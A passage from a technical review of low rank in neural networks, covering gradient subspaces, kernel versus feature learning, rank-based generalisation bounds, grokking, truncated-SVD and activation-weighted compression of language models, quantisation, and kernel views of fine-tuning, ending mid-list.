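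Noise from small batches can explain the difference. Suppose the loss is ½(1,000x² + y²), and random batches keep x about 0.01 away from its best value while y is still at 1. The gradient is then (10, 1), with 99.5% of its length along x. Setting x to zero would lower the loss only from 0.55 to 0.50, and the next noisy batch would undo the gain, so lasting progress has to come from y. In real networks, the gradient does leave the top subspace soon after training switches from small batches to the full training set, provided the learning rate is small.

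*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) tested which part of the gradient reduces the training loss. After a period of ordinary SGD, restricting every further step to the top subspace stopped the loss from falling. When the top subspace was instead removed from every step, the loss fell as before, even though this discards most of the gradient. Networks trained without the top subspace from the start often matched or exceeded the accuracy of SGD on a small subset of CIFAR-10, but many of these runs diverged at larger learning rates.

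That instability suggests the steep directions still matter. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of each update separately after 4,000 steps of training. The size of the part outside the top subspace largely determined how fast the network learned, while the size of the part inside it mainly affected stability.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) defines the "bulk" by how the final weights respond to small changes in the initial ones, rather than by the Hessian, so its results only appear to contradict the earlier finding. Its bulk consists of directions in which such changes pass through training almost unaltered, so training hardly uses these directions. SGD confined to a subspace of this bulk made no progress unless the subspace had around 4,000 dimensions. It needed about 1,000 dimensions when confined to directions in which training amplifies the changes,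 and worked with around 300 in directions in which training damps them.

Learning therefore seems to need more directions than there are classes, but far fewer than there are weights. This agrees with the kernel account's long tail of weak eigenvalues, and with the finding of Nikolaou and colleagues that better models reach further into that tail. This result does not distinguish the kernel regime from feature learning, because the top subspace can rotate slowly as the features change. A training path of a few hundred dimensions also does not limit the rank of any weight matrix.

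## Rank and generalisation

Much of the interest in low rank comes from the hope that it explains why networks with more weights than training examples still predict well on new data. The kernel account supports that hope only if the kernel regime predicts how accurate real networks are. Even then, low rank might accompany good predictions without causing them.

### Learning curves of the kernel and the network

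Test error often falls with the number of training examples n roughly like n^(−β). Comparing two methods by β is more reliable than comparing their errors at a single n, because the better method on a small training set can be the worse one on a large set. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured β for a convolutional network, for the NTK of the same network at initialisation and for the infinite-width NTK. Each method had to tell dogs from horses in artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. All three used the NTK scaling and the same optimiser, so they would coincide at infinite width.

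| Method | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| NTK of the network at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network kept its lead with a learning rate three times higher or ten times lower, with full batches, without momentum and without early stopping. Its exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33.

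Changing the network's width from 64 channels to 16 or 1,024 gave exponents of about 0.28, still well above the kernels'. But with the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network lowered its error at first, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer on a second task, telling odd from even digits in photographs of house numbers, where Vyas and colleagues were able to use a width of 4,096.

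The network and its initial kernel behaved alike for about 140 batches, or half a pass through the data, and then diverged. This early agreement resembles the early linear phase that Hu and colleagues analysed. Vyas and colleagues also recomputed the NTK from the trained weights and used this "after-kernel" for a new kernel regression. When they trained the network and fitted the after-kernel on the same examples, the two were about equally accurate, so the change in the kernel accounts for the network's advantage over the initial kernel. The after-kernel kept improving as the network's training set grew to about a million images, so no single learned kernel explains the whole learning curve.

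More recent learning curves show how much the comparison depends on the task. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) found that the NTK was about as accurate as a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for up to roughly 10,000 training examples. It also tested multi-index functions, which depend on a few directions of the input, and staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which build up from one input coordinate to several. With about 1,000 examples or more, the network's error on both was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. So the kernel does worst against the network on targets that are low-rank in their inputs, where a preference for low rank should help most.

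In some settings the kernel solution is better. In Wang and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the linearised model outperformed the networks whose weight spectra had not changed. In an artificial example described below, a network starts with an accurate kernel solution and then loses it. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the network has the better exponent on every data set.

### Counting the parameters of a low-rank matrix

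The usual argument that low rank helps generalisation is that low-rank matrices have fewer free parameters. A matrix with m rows, d columns and rank r is a product of an m × r matrix and an r × d matrix, so r(m + d) numbers are enough to specify it. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 can be specified with 20,000 numbers instead of a million.

When fewer numbers describe a network, there are fewer possible networks. If there are k numbers, and each matters only to a finite precision that gives it C distinguishable settings, there are C^k distinguishable networks. For one network chosen in advance, the error on N training examples is typically within about 1/√N of the error on new data. A bound that holds for all C^k networks at once is larger by a factor of about √(k log C). The gap between training and test error is therefore at most of order √(k/N), ignoring logarithmic factors,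 whichever of these networks training picks.

Trained matrices rarely have exactly low rank. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) extend the argument to singular values that are small but not zero. They split each matrix at a threshold τ. If the p-th powers of the singular values sum to S, at most S/τ^p of the values can exceed τ, so the part above the threshold has low rank, and they bound its contribution by counting its parameters. The part below has a small Frobenius norm, so they apply an older norm-based bound to it. They choose τ to balance the two contributions.

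For a network with L layers of widths w₁, …, w_L (w₀ is the number of inputs), the resulting bound is

gap ≲ L^(p/(p+2)) · √(L/N) · √(R₁ + … + R_L)

R_ℓ = P^(2p/(p+2)) · s_ℓ^(2/(p+2)) · (w_ℓ + w_{ℓ−1})^(1 + p/(p+2))

This version uses the same p for every layer and an activation function no steeper than ReLU. It leaves out logarithms, constants from the loss function and terms that do not depend on the weights. P is the length of the longest input times the product of all the layers' spectral norms. s_ℓ is a soft rank, the sum of (σᵢ/σ₁)^p over the layer's singular values. This soft rank equals the ordinary rank as p approaches 0 and the stable rank at p = 2. For the earlier matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of size 1, it is 101 in that limit, 11 at p = 1 and 2 at p = 2.

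The bound holds for all p between 0 and 2 at once, so one can choose p after training. A larger p gives small singular values less weight but brings the norms into the bound. For example, a network might have ten layers of width 1,000, each with spectral norm 2 and singular values in those proportions, and inputs of length one. Moving from p = 0 to p = 1 then lowers the soft-rank factor from 101 to about 5. But the factor containing P rises from 1 to about 100, and the widths contribute another factor of 13, so p = 0 gives the better bound.

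At p = 0 the norms drop out and only the parameter count remains:

gap ≲ √( (L/N) × Σ (w_ℓ + w_{ℓ−1}) · rank(A_ℓ) )

where A_ℓ is the weight matrix of layer ℓ. With equal widths W and ranks r, the number of examples needed grows like WrL², compared with W²L² when all weights count. The new bound is therefore better if the rank is much smaller than the width. It also avoids the exponential dependence on depth in some earlier bounds. One of those contains the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, which is r^L if every layer has r singular values of 1, or ten billion for ten layers of rank 10.

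For real networks, this bound is still too large to be useful. For a network with five layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, trained on 50,000 examples, the formula gives 3.2, compared with 22 when every weight is counted. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so neither figure rules anything out, even without the logarithmic factors. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are uninformative for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively. In their MNIST experiments, where they enforced low rank during training, the bound grew much more slowly with width than earlier ones did.

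The bound also requires low-rank weights, whereas Yu and Wu found low-rank features and full-rank weights in transformers. The final weights also have full rank in the kernel regime. The theorem does allow subtracting a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as the initial weights, so that the bound depends on the update instead. This would suit LoRA, which limits the update's rank from the start. But if an update at width m has a few singular values of size 1/√m, as under NTK scaling, then each R_ℓ is proportional to m for every choice of p. The bound therefore gets worse as the network widens, even though the network's predictions converge to those of the limiting kernel.

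### Grokking

A network *groks* when its test accuracy rises long after it has fitted the training data. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of all pairs of numbers. After a million steps, its training accuracy was perfect, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs was close to chance. By about ten million steps, its test accuracy had jumped to 100%. Because of this delay, researchers can study whether rank falls before the network generalises, and whether forcing the rank down makes it generalise sooner.

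Lyu and colleagues proved that a kernel phase can cause the delay. They consider smooth networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. The weights start at α times a fixed vector, where α is large and the initial output is zero. Training uses a small weight decay λ, which after time t has shrunk the weights to roughly αe^(−λt) times that vector. While this factor is large, a tiny change in the weights' direction is enough to fit the data, and the network computes the kernel solution.

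The factor reaches 1 at time ln(α)/λ. For any constant c between 0 and 1 and sufficiently large α, the network is still at the kernel solution at time (1 − c)ln(α)/λ, but by time (1 + c)ln(α)/λ its weights satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest-norm fit (or, in classification, the largest margin). The switch is therefore short compared with the training time before it. Unlike in the usual kernel regime, the weights have lost most of their initial size by the time of the switch, but they have kept their direction.

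Matrix completion shows how the switch affects rank. Lyu and colleagues hid 95% of a 97 × 97 multiplication table, a matrix of rank one, and trained the model UUᵀ − VVᵀ from the example with one missing entry. The kernel solution again sets every hidden entry to zero. The later conditions favour the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, although the proof does not establish that training reaches it at the moment of the switch. A separate theorem shows that, with enough visible entries, training eventually recovers the matrix almost exactly. In the experiment, the training loss vanished after about ten steps and the test loss fell after about a million. With the published settings, the predicted switch time, ln(α)/λ, is 230,000 steps, which is reasonable agreement for a theorem about infinitely large α.

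In this model, rank and test error fall together because weight decay drives both. Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not establish whether the same happens in networks that grok on arithmetic. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, examined this in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97. Of 30 runs with the standard weight decay, 29 grokked. The remaining run and six runs with weaker decay only memorised the training data. The table shows how many singular values carry 99% of each final matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

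| Matrix | Runs that grokked (mean) | Runs that only memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 30 | 34–44 |
| Query | 4 | 4 |
| Key | 4 | 4–19 |
| Value | 24 | 30–31 |
| Input to the MLP block | 18 | 68–84 |
| Output of the MLP block | 12 | 61–79 |
| Unembedding | 24 | 62–73 |

The lowest ranks in the table come from the architecture, as Mehendale and Chopra warn, and are unrelated to grokking. The network outputs its answer at the last position, which always holds an equals sign, so each attention head forms only one query vector. The gradients of that head's query and key matrices therefore have rank 1, and four heads together give rank 4. The query matrices of the runs that failed to grok also have rank 4. The key matrices with 18 or 19 directions come from the runs with the weakest weight decay, which leaves about 8% of the initial weights in place after 25,000 steps.

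The MLP matrices do distinguish the runs that grokked from those that did not. Every run that grokked had memorised its training data within 250 steps, but reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. In all runs, the effective rank of the MLP's input matrix first fell to about 60% of its initial value as weight decay erased the random weights. In the runs that grokked, it then fell again, most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy passed 95%. From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by 60% in these runs and by 15–23% in the others.

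Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression follows grokking, but the timing alone supports a weaker claim. The second drop in rank began when test accuracy averaged 34%, about 1,900 steps before it reached 95%, so rank and test error were changing at the same time for much of the transition.

Their interventions are better evidence about cause. They wrote a weight matrix as a product AB with a limited inner dimension, which caps the matrix's rank from the first step. The first row of the table uses the same product without the cap.

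| Rank cap | MLP input: runs that grokked | Mean step | Embedding: runs that grokked | Mean step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The trained network needs only about 13 directions of the MLP's input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so most of these caps are high enough to allow the solution. They still made grokking less reliable. The uncapped product is an essential control because factorisation itself changes training. In a separate network with one hidden layer, factorisation without a cap made grokking seven to eight times faster. Comparing a capped product with an ordinary matrix would make that speedup look like an effect of low rank.

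With five runs per row and start times that vary by thousands of steps, a modest speed-up could go unnoticed. The caps also lower the rank before the network has learned the general rule, so losing directions later, as the network discards what it memorised, could still be part of how it generalises.

Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, presents contrary evidence. These transformers normalise their queries and keys, so ordinary weight decay shrinks the query and key matrices without changing what the network computes. Li replaced it with a decay similar to a nuclear-norm penalty, much like that of Andriianov and colleagues. The stable rank of these matrices fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps, and test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps. With ordinary decay, test accuracy was still below 50% at 3,000 steps.

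In Li's experiment, low rank did come before generalisation. But Li reports no results from repeated runs and does not claim a causal link. The new decay also changes more than the rank, since it keeps moving the weights after the training gradient has vanished. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network, a nuclear-norm penalty on the first layer delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200, and a penalty three times stronger prevented learning.

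### Low rank without generalisation

Random labels give a simple test of whether rank tracks generalisation, because nothing learned from them can carry over to new examples. Göring and colleagues trained one ResNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and another with shuffled labels. They counted how many leading directions of the last layer's feature kernel account for 95% of the trained function. This count, which is closely related to rank, did not distinguish the two networks. The theorem of Zangrando and colleagues may explain this, since its limit on the rank after neural collapse holds whether or not the labels mean anything.

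A low-rank network can still have enough free parameters to memorise its training set. Five layers of width 1,000 and rank 10 have about 100,000 free parameters, twice the number of training labels in CIFAR-10. An explanation of generalisation based on parameter counting therefore needs the rank to be low relative to the amount of data, not only relative to the width.

Networks can also generalise without low rank. Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network reached 100% test accuracy on modular addition, yet keeping its outputs within 10% required 122 to 127 of the first layer's 128 directions. The same network trained on random labels required 123. The count is high partly because squared error forces the network to reproduce every detail of its targets. With cross-entropy, the count eventually fell to between 70 and 81, but it was still about 120 just after the network had grokked.

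A preference for few directions can ruin a good solution. Lyu and colleagues showed this by training the diagonal model of Woodworth and colleagues as a linear classifier. The kernel phase favours small squared coefficients, and the later phase favours few non-zero ones. When 3 of 100,000 input coordinates determined the label, the classifier grokked from 256 examples. When the true rule used all the coordinates and separated the classes by a wide margin, the classifier reached perfect test accuracy in the kernel phase but later fell to nearly 50%, which Lyu and colleagues call "misgrokking".

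The example is artificial and concerns sparsity rather than the rank of a full weight matrix, but it shows that the benefit comes from a match between the training method's preference and the data. Natural data may often favour simple rules, in which case a preference for low rank would usually help, but we can't infer this property of the data from the kernel or the rank.

Göring and colleagues claim more broadly that how strongly a network learns features is decoupled from how useful those features are. They measured strength by how much the NTK changed during training, and usefulness by how much lower the network's test error was than the kernel's. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the NTK changed by similar amounts with true and shuffled labels. On staircase functions it changed more with true labels, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and barely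 affected the test error.

These experiments count against inferring generalisation from the size of the kernel's change, but they do not show that the change is irrelevant. The after-kernel of Vyas and colleagues is as accurate as the network, so the new kernel contains what the network gained. The size of the change does not distinguish a kernel that has moved towards a useful pattern in the images from one that has moved equally far, from the same starting point, towards an arbitrary list of labels.

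A more informative measure would take account of the kernel that training arrives at. The bound of Oymak and colleagues already improves a great deal with the final Jacobian in place of the initial one. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* derives a bound directly from the trained weights. It uses an effective dimension, which, when the network's curvature is negligible, equals

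Σ (μᵢ / (μᵢ + λ))²

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ/n for the trained Jacobian J, and λ is the weight decay. Eigenvalues well above λ count as almost one and those well below as almost zero. With eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the effective dimension is 1.83.

When the training error is near zero, the gap between training and test error is at most of order D/n, where D is the average effective dimension. A network that fits pure noise has a large gap, so its effective dimension must be comparable to n, even if its kernel changes little. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the noise is Gaussian or similarly well behaved and that predictions respond smoothly to small changes in the labels. It defines test error using fresh noisy labels for the training inputs, so it does not bound the error on inputs outside the training set.

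## Compressing a trained network by truncating its weights

Low rank also has a practical benefit, because a low-rank matrix takes less memory. One can compress a trained weight matrix by keeping its r largest singular values and setting the rest to zero, a method called *truncated singular value decomposition*, or truncated SVD. No other matrix of rank r is closer to the original in the Frobenius norm, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Balzano and colleagues trace this result to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936. Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every norm that depends only on the singular values.

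To save space, we store the truncated matrix as two thin factors, which for m rows and n columns takes the r(m + n) numbers counted earlier instead of mn. For a square matrix, this saves space only when r is less than half the width, and halving the storage means keeping only a quarter of the singular values. For example, cutting a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix to rank 250 reduces the storage from 1,000,000 numbers to 500,000.

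### Truncation in the kernel regime

In the kernel regime the final matrix is almost the random initial one. When a large square random matrix has singular values between 0 and 2, as in the earlier examples, their density is

√(4 − s²) / π

The largest quarter of the singular values lie above 1.27 and hold 62% of the squared Frobenius norm. Keeping only these halves the storage but discards the other 38%, giving a relative error of about 61%, the square root of the discarded share. If the inputs have no preferred direction, the layer's outputs have about the same relative error. No matrix of the same rank has a smaller error than the truncated SVD.

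Truncation can cause a large error even when the stable rank is low. The earlier matrix, with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, has a stable rank of 2, yet keeping its 25 largest singular values leaves a relative error of 62%.

Truncation also does little to preserve what the network learned, because the retained directions are mostly those of the random matrix. If the update is unrelated to those directions, truncation keeps only about a quarter of the update's squared length.

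A lazy network should compress much better if we store the update separately from the initial weights. A computer can regenerate the initial matrix from the seed of its random number generator, so storing a width-1,000 layer with a rank-10 update takes only 20,000 numbers and the seed. Running the layer still requires multiplying by the full matrix, so this saves disk space but no computation. Real updates also have many small components that a rank-10 version would lose.

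Another way to exploit low-rank updates is to choose the directions before training. In *Efficient Low-Dimensional Compression of Overparameterized Models*, Kwon, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced a product of L square matrices of width d with a narrower product, which reduces the number of weights from Ld² to 2dr + (L − 2)r². With three matrices, d = 1,000 and r = 10, the number falls from three million to 20,100. The weights start tiny, so no large random matrix remains after training. Using such products in the next-to-last layer of nonlinear networks more than doubled training efficiency without hurting generalisation. They warn that truncating a wide network before training has nearly converged can slow training or lead to a worse solution.

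### Removing singular values from a lazy network

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested truncation on networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. To make one network lazy, they multiplied its outputs by 15 before converting them to class probabilities. The lazy network reached 44% test accuracy, compared with 53% for an ordinary network. They then removed singular values from the three hidden layers of each network, smallest first.

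Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values barely changed the ordinary network's accuracy but significantly reduced the lazy network's. The lazy network continued to lose more accuracy relative to its starting point until about 90% of the singular values were gone, when both networks were close to guessing.

The shape of the first layer helps explain why the smallest fifth of the singular values matter. The layer has 3,072 inputs, and the singular values of a random matrix of that shape all lie well away from zero, so the smallest fifth hold about 10% of the squared Frobenius norm. In a random 512 × 512 matrix, they hold only 0.7%. The factor of 15 probably adds to the damage because it lets the lazy network fit the labels with much smaller changes in its raw outputs. A disturbance that an ordinary network would tolerate can then swamp what the lazy one learned.

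A second experiment separated the effect of random layers from that of the output factor. Staats and colleagues trained two networks with four hidden layers, but froze the first two layers of one at their random initial weights. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values from the first two layers until 80% of their sum was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the partly frozen one dropped to chance level.

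The first two matrices of the partly frozen network are what the kernel account predicts for very wide layers, although the network as a whole is not in the kernel regime, because its later layers trained freely. Truncating these two matrices did far more harm than truncating trained ones. Staats and colleagues suggest that the layers after a lazy matrix come to depend on small details of its output, which compression easily destroys.

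### Small singular values in transformers

The same paper examined the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size and split them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in all matrices of one type and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

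Removing the largest tenth always did the most harm. In the query, key and value matrices, the harm declined steadily from the largest tenth to the smallest. In the two projections of the MLP block, which are not square, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle.

In these projections, the singular vectors with the largest and smallest singular values overlapped strongly with the main axes of variation of the layer's incoming activations. A small singular value can still have a large effect if the activations along its direction are strong. Plain truncation does not account for this because it uses only the weights.

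Staats and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects truncation by removing singular values from BERT either before or after fine-tuning it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply, whereas removing it before left the final accuracy within the spread of five random seeds. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on small singular values, and that truncating an aligned model could erase its alignment.

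The comparison does not quite establish this, because fine-tuning can repair the damage from truncation only if the truncation comes first. Separating the two explanations would require some further training for the model truncated after fine-tuning. The experiment also did not measure alignment, but it does give a good practical reason to test a compressed model on the task it was fine-tuned for.

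### Weighting the error by the activations

A layer has to produce the right outputs on the inputs it actually receives, so practical methods minimise the output error instead of the weight error. Let h be a vector of incoming activations and A the average of hhᵀ over some sample text, called calibration data. For a replacement matrix Ŵ, the average squared output error is

average of ‖(W − Ŵ)h‖² = ‖(W − Ŵ)A^(1/2)‖²

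with the Frobenius norm on the right. The best Ŵ of rank r comes from truncating the SVD of WA^(1/2) and multiplying the result by A^(−1/2).

Suppose W has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the activations have typical size 0.1 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Plain truncation to rank one keeps the singular value 2 and loses 96% of the squared output. Truncation weighted by activation size compares 2 × 0.1 with 1 × 1, so it keeps the singular value 1 and loses only 4%.

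This also makes random matrices easier to compress. Suppose a quarter of the directions hold 95% of the squared length of the activations. Projecting the inputs onto those directions before applying a random W gives a matrix of the same rank as before, but the relative output error is √0.05, or 22%, instead of 61%. The improvement comes entirely from the features, since the weights are still far from low-rank. This is how Yu and Wu could compress transformers whose weights were not low-rank. Successful compression is therefore not evidence for or against the kernel account, because a lazy network can also have low-rank features.

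Khilar (2026), in *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression*, compared activation error and weight error on Pythia 1.4B, reducing only the attention-output matrices to a quarter of full rank. Across nine variants of related methods, the rank correlation with perplexity was +0.97 for activation error and −0.43 for weight error. One method reconstructed the weights 37% better than SVD-LLM, the standard activation-weighted method, but had a perplexity of 159, compared with 50 for SVD-LLM. Activation error is an imperfect guide, since a newer version of SVD-LLM had lower activation error than the original but higher perplexity.

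The uncompressed model's perplexity was 11.8, so even the best of these results is poor, although the matrices hold only about 7% of the model's weights. Staats and colleagues had found that this type of matrix was the closest to random and the least sensitive in the smaller Pythia model, but they removed only a tenth of the singular values at a time. Evidently, a random-looking spectrum doesn't mean that a matrix can be removed without harming the model.

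Some methods weight the output side as well. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, truncate G^(1/2)WA^(1/2), where G is the average of ggᵀ and g holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Errors that barely affect the loss therefore get little weight. With 70% of the weights kept in every layer of Llama 3-8B, the method gave a perplexity of 16.2 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 34.6 for SVD-LLM.

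*SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) learns a scaling factor for each row and column instead of calculating the weighting from A. The scaling lowered the matrices' effective rank, and the size of the reduction correlated strongly with the compression loss. This low rank is a property of the scaled matrix, which already contains information about the activations.

### How far language models compress

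Thoma and colleagues combined their weighting with a search for how much to truncate each layer. The table shows two models' perplexity on WikiText-2 and on C4, a large collection of web text, and their average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 33%. The percentages in the first column refer to the weights in the linear layers, excluding the output layer.

| Weights kept | Llama 3-8B: WikiText-2 | C4 | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: WikiText-2 | C4 | Accuracy |
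|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.1 | 9.5 | 63.3% | 9.7 | 15.5 | 62.0% |
| 90% | 6.5 | 10.9 | 61.8% | 9.8 | 16.0 | 62.6% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 16.9 | 56.8% | 10.3 | 17.9 | 59.0% |
| 70% | 10.7 | 33.7 | 49.9% | 11.7 | 28.1 | 53.3% |
| 60% | 16.1 | 63.8 | 44.2% | 15.1 | 54.4 | 45.6% |

Dropping 55% of a square matrix's singular values reduces its storage by only 10%. The 90% row therefore shows that these models can do without many directions with little loss of accuracy. By 60% storage, both models have lost more than half of their accuracy above guessing.

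Perplexity also rises much faster on C4 than on WikiText-2. The calibration data came from WikiText-2, so the method kept the directions that matter for Wikipedia articles. The features are low-rank relative to a particular kind of text, so a model compressed for one kind can lose directions it needs for another.

Singular values are a poor guide to how much each layer can lose. When Thoma and colleagues set each layer's rank by the share of its squared singular values discarded, Llama 3-8B at 60% had a perplexity of 65.7, about twice the 34.0 from cutting every layer equally. Setting the ranks by how much truncating each layer changed the model's output lowered the perplexity to 27.6. Penalising cuts in early layers, whose errors pass through the rest of the network, lowered it to 16.1. Many methods also calibrate every layer on the original model's activations, even though compressing earlier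 layers changes the inputs to later ones. *AA-SVD* (2026) addresses this problem.

Papers on these methods use different tests and different definitions of the compression ratio. In *LowRankArena*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-ran five published methods under the same conditions and found that none was best on every model. Results also differed greatly between model generations. With 80% of the weights kept, SVD-LLM raised C4 perplexity from 7.2 to 16.4 for the original Llama 7B, but from 9.1 to 80.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

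#### Pruning and speed

*Structured pruning*, which removes whole neurons or attention heads, is the main alternative that also yields smaller matrices. In the comparison by Shao and colleagues, low-rank methods were competitive with pruning on multiple-choice tests but worse at predicting text. When Llama-3.1-8B was cut to 60% of its weights without retraining, the best low-rank method had a C4 perplexity of 51.8, compared with 34.9 for LLM-Pruner.

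Truncation also speeds models up less than the reduction in storage suggests. Shao and colleagues used SVD-LLM to compress Llama-3.1-8B to 60% of its original size and ran it on an RTX A5000 graphics card. With long prompts, the first token appeared 3.4 times sooner, but the complete response took only about 5% less time. When the model mostly generated text, it ran at 68% of its original speed. Generation produces one token at a time, so moving data and launching operations take up much of the time, and replacing one matrix with two thin ones adds operations.

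#### Quantisation

*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits and works on matrices of any rank. For modest savings, it is much better than truncation. We can halve the storage of the earlier random matrix by rounding its 16-bit entries to 8 bits, with evenly spaced levels up to the largest entry in each row. The relative error is then about 1%, compared with 61% for truncation.

In *SPQ*, Yao and Gultepe (2026) measured what truncation adds to 8-bit quantisation. With quantisation alone, Llama-2-7B took up 7.21 GB and had a perplexity of 4.72. Truncating the attention matrices as well reduced the size by 1.5%, to 7.10 GB, and raised perplexity to 4.76.

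Low rank becomes more useful when memory is so tight that rounding alone does serious damage. *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) reports that truncation alone did worse than the quantisation method GPTQ at the memory budget of a 3-bit Llama-7B. But removing 30% of the weights by truncation and storing the rest in 4 bits takes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 bits per original weight, and gave a perplexity of 9.97, 39% lower than 3-bit GPTQ. At 1.5 GB, truncation with 16-bit numbers gave a perplexity of 99.6, while truncating less and using 2-bit numbers gave 14.7.

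### Keeping the kernel and replacing the weights

The NTK has a more direct use in compression that does not involve low rank. If the kernel determines how a very wide network trains and what it predicts, any network with the same kernel that needs less memory or computation should do equally well. Gu, Du and colleagues (2022) built such networks in *“Lossless” Compression of Deep Neural Networks*.

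They considered fully connected networks and inputs drawn from K overlapping Gaussian classes, with the number of examples and the number of input coordinates growing in proportion. In the infinite-width limit, they proved that the NTK then approaches

β · (Gram matrix of the data) + (a matrix of rank at most K + 1) + c · (identity matrix)

This expression depends on the activation functions only through a few numbers, and it does not depend on the distribution of the random weights as long as the weights are independent, with mean zero, variance one and a finite fourth moment.

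The weights can therefore be very crude. Gu and colleagues set each one to zero with probability ε and otherwise to 1/√(1 − ε) or −1/√(1 − ε) with equal probability, which keeps the variance at one. With ε = 0.9, about nine in ten weights are zero and the rest are about ±3.16. The researchers also replaced the activation functions with step functions, choosing the steps so that the few numbers in the kernel matched those of the original network.

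Experiments from 2022 used networks with three fully connected layers and a trainable output layer, on MNIST and on features that the image classifier VGG19 had extracted from CIFAR-10. The compression method matched the kernel of the hidden features, which is closely related to the NTK. The compressed networks needed up to 1,000 times less memory with little loss of accuracy, and at equal memory they were more accurate than networks pruned by removing the smallest weights.

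Storing each weight in fewer bits cannot alone account for that factor. If 90% of the weights are zero and the others take two values, an ideal code needs 0.57 bits per weight, a 56-fold reduction from 32 bits. The remaining reduction probably comes from comparing networks of different widths.

This method saves space only by storing each entry in fewer bits. It is not low-rank compression, because each new matrix has the same dimensions as the one it replaces and, if it is large, almost certainly has full rank. Its singular values follow the same distribution as those of a dense Gaussian matrix, so keeping only the largest quarter of them in a square matrix would again leave an error of 61%.

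The method draws new random weights, unrelated to the old ones, and the new network must then be trained, so the method does not compress weights that a network has already learned. Outside the kernel regime, the trained weights contain features that the initial kernel lacks, and matching that kernel would not preserve them.

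## Fine-tuning with low-rank updates

The kernel account is more convincing for fine-tuning, in which a pretrained network trains further on a new task. The NTK can be calculated at any starting weights, not only random ones, so a kernel calculated after pretraining reflects the features that the network has already learned. Researchers call the kernel of a finite network the *empirical NTK*. The weights also need to move less, and only the update needs to be low-rank, so the final matrices can keep their full rank.

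Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use a small example to show why a good starting point favours the kernel regime. A linear network computes f(x) = vᵀWUx, with v fixed. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is χ. One gradient step changes W and U by amounts proportional to χ, so the output changes by terms proportional to χ, which the kernel predicts, and a term proportional to χ², which it doesn't. With constants set to one, the χ² term is as large as the others when χ = 1, as in early pretraining, but only a hundredth of their size when χ = 0.01.

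Malladi and colleagues extend this argument to infinitely wide transformers. Their theorem assumes that wider pretrained networks start out ever closer to solving the new task, which is plausible only if the task resembles pretraining. They therefore turn classification into filling in a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, they append "It was", a blank and a full stop, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Without such a prompt, fine-tuning needs a new output layer, and the assumption fails.

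### Which tasks stay in the kernel regime

In 2022, Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random training sets for each. A run counted as kernel behaviour if it met three conditions:

- Kernel regression reached at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning.
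- The linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
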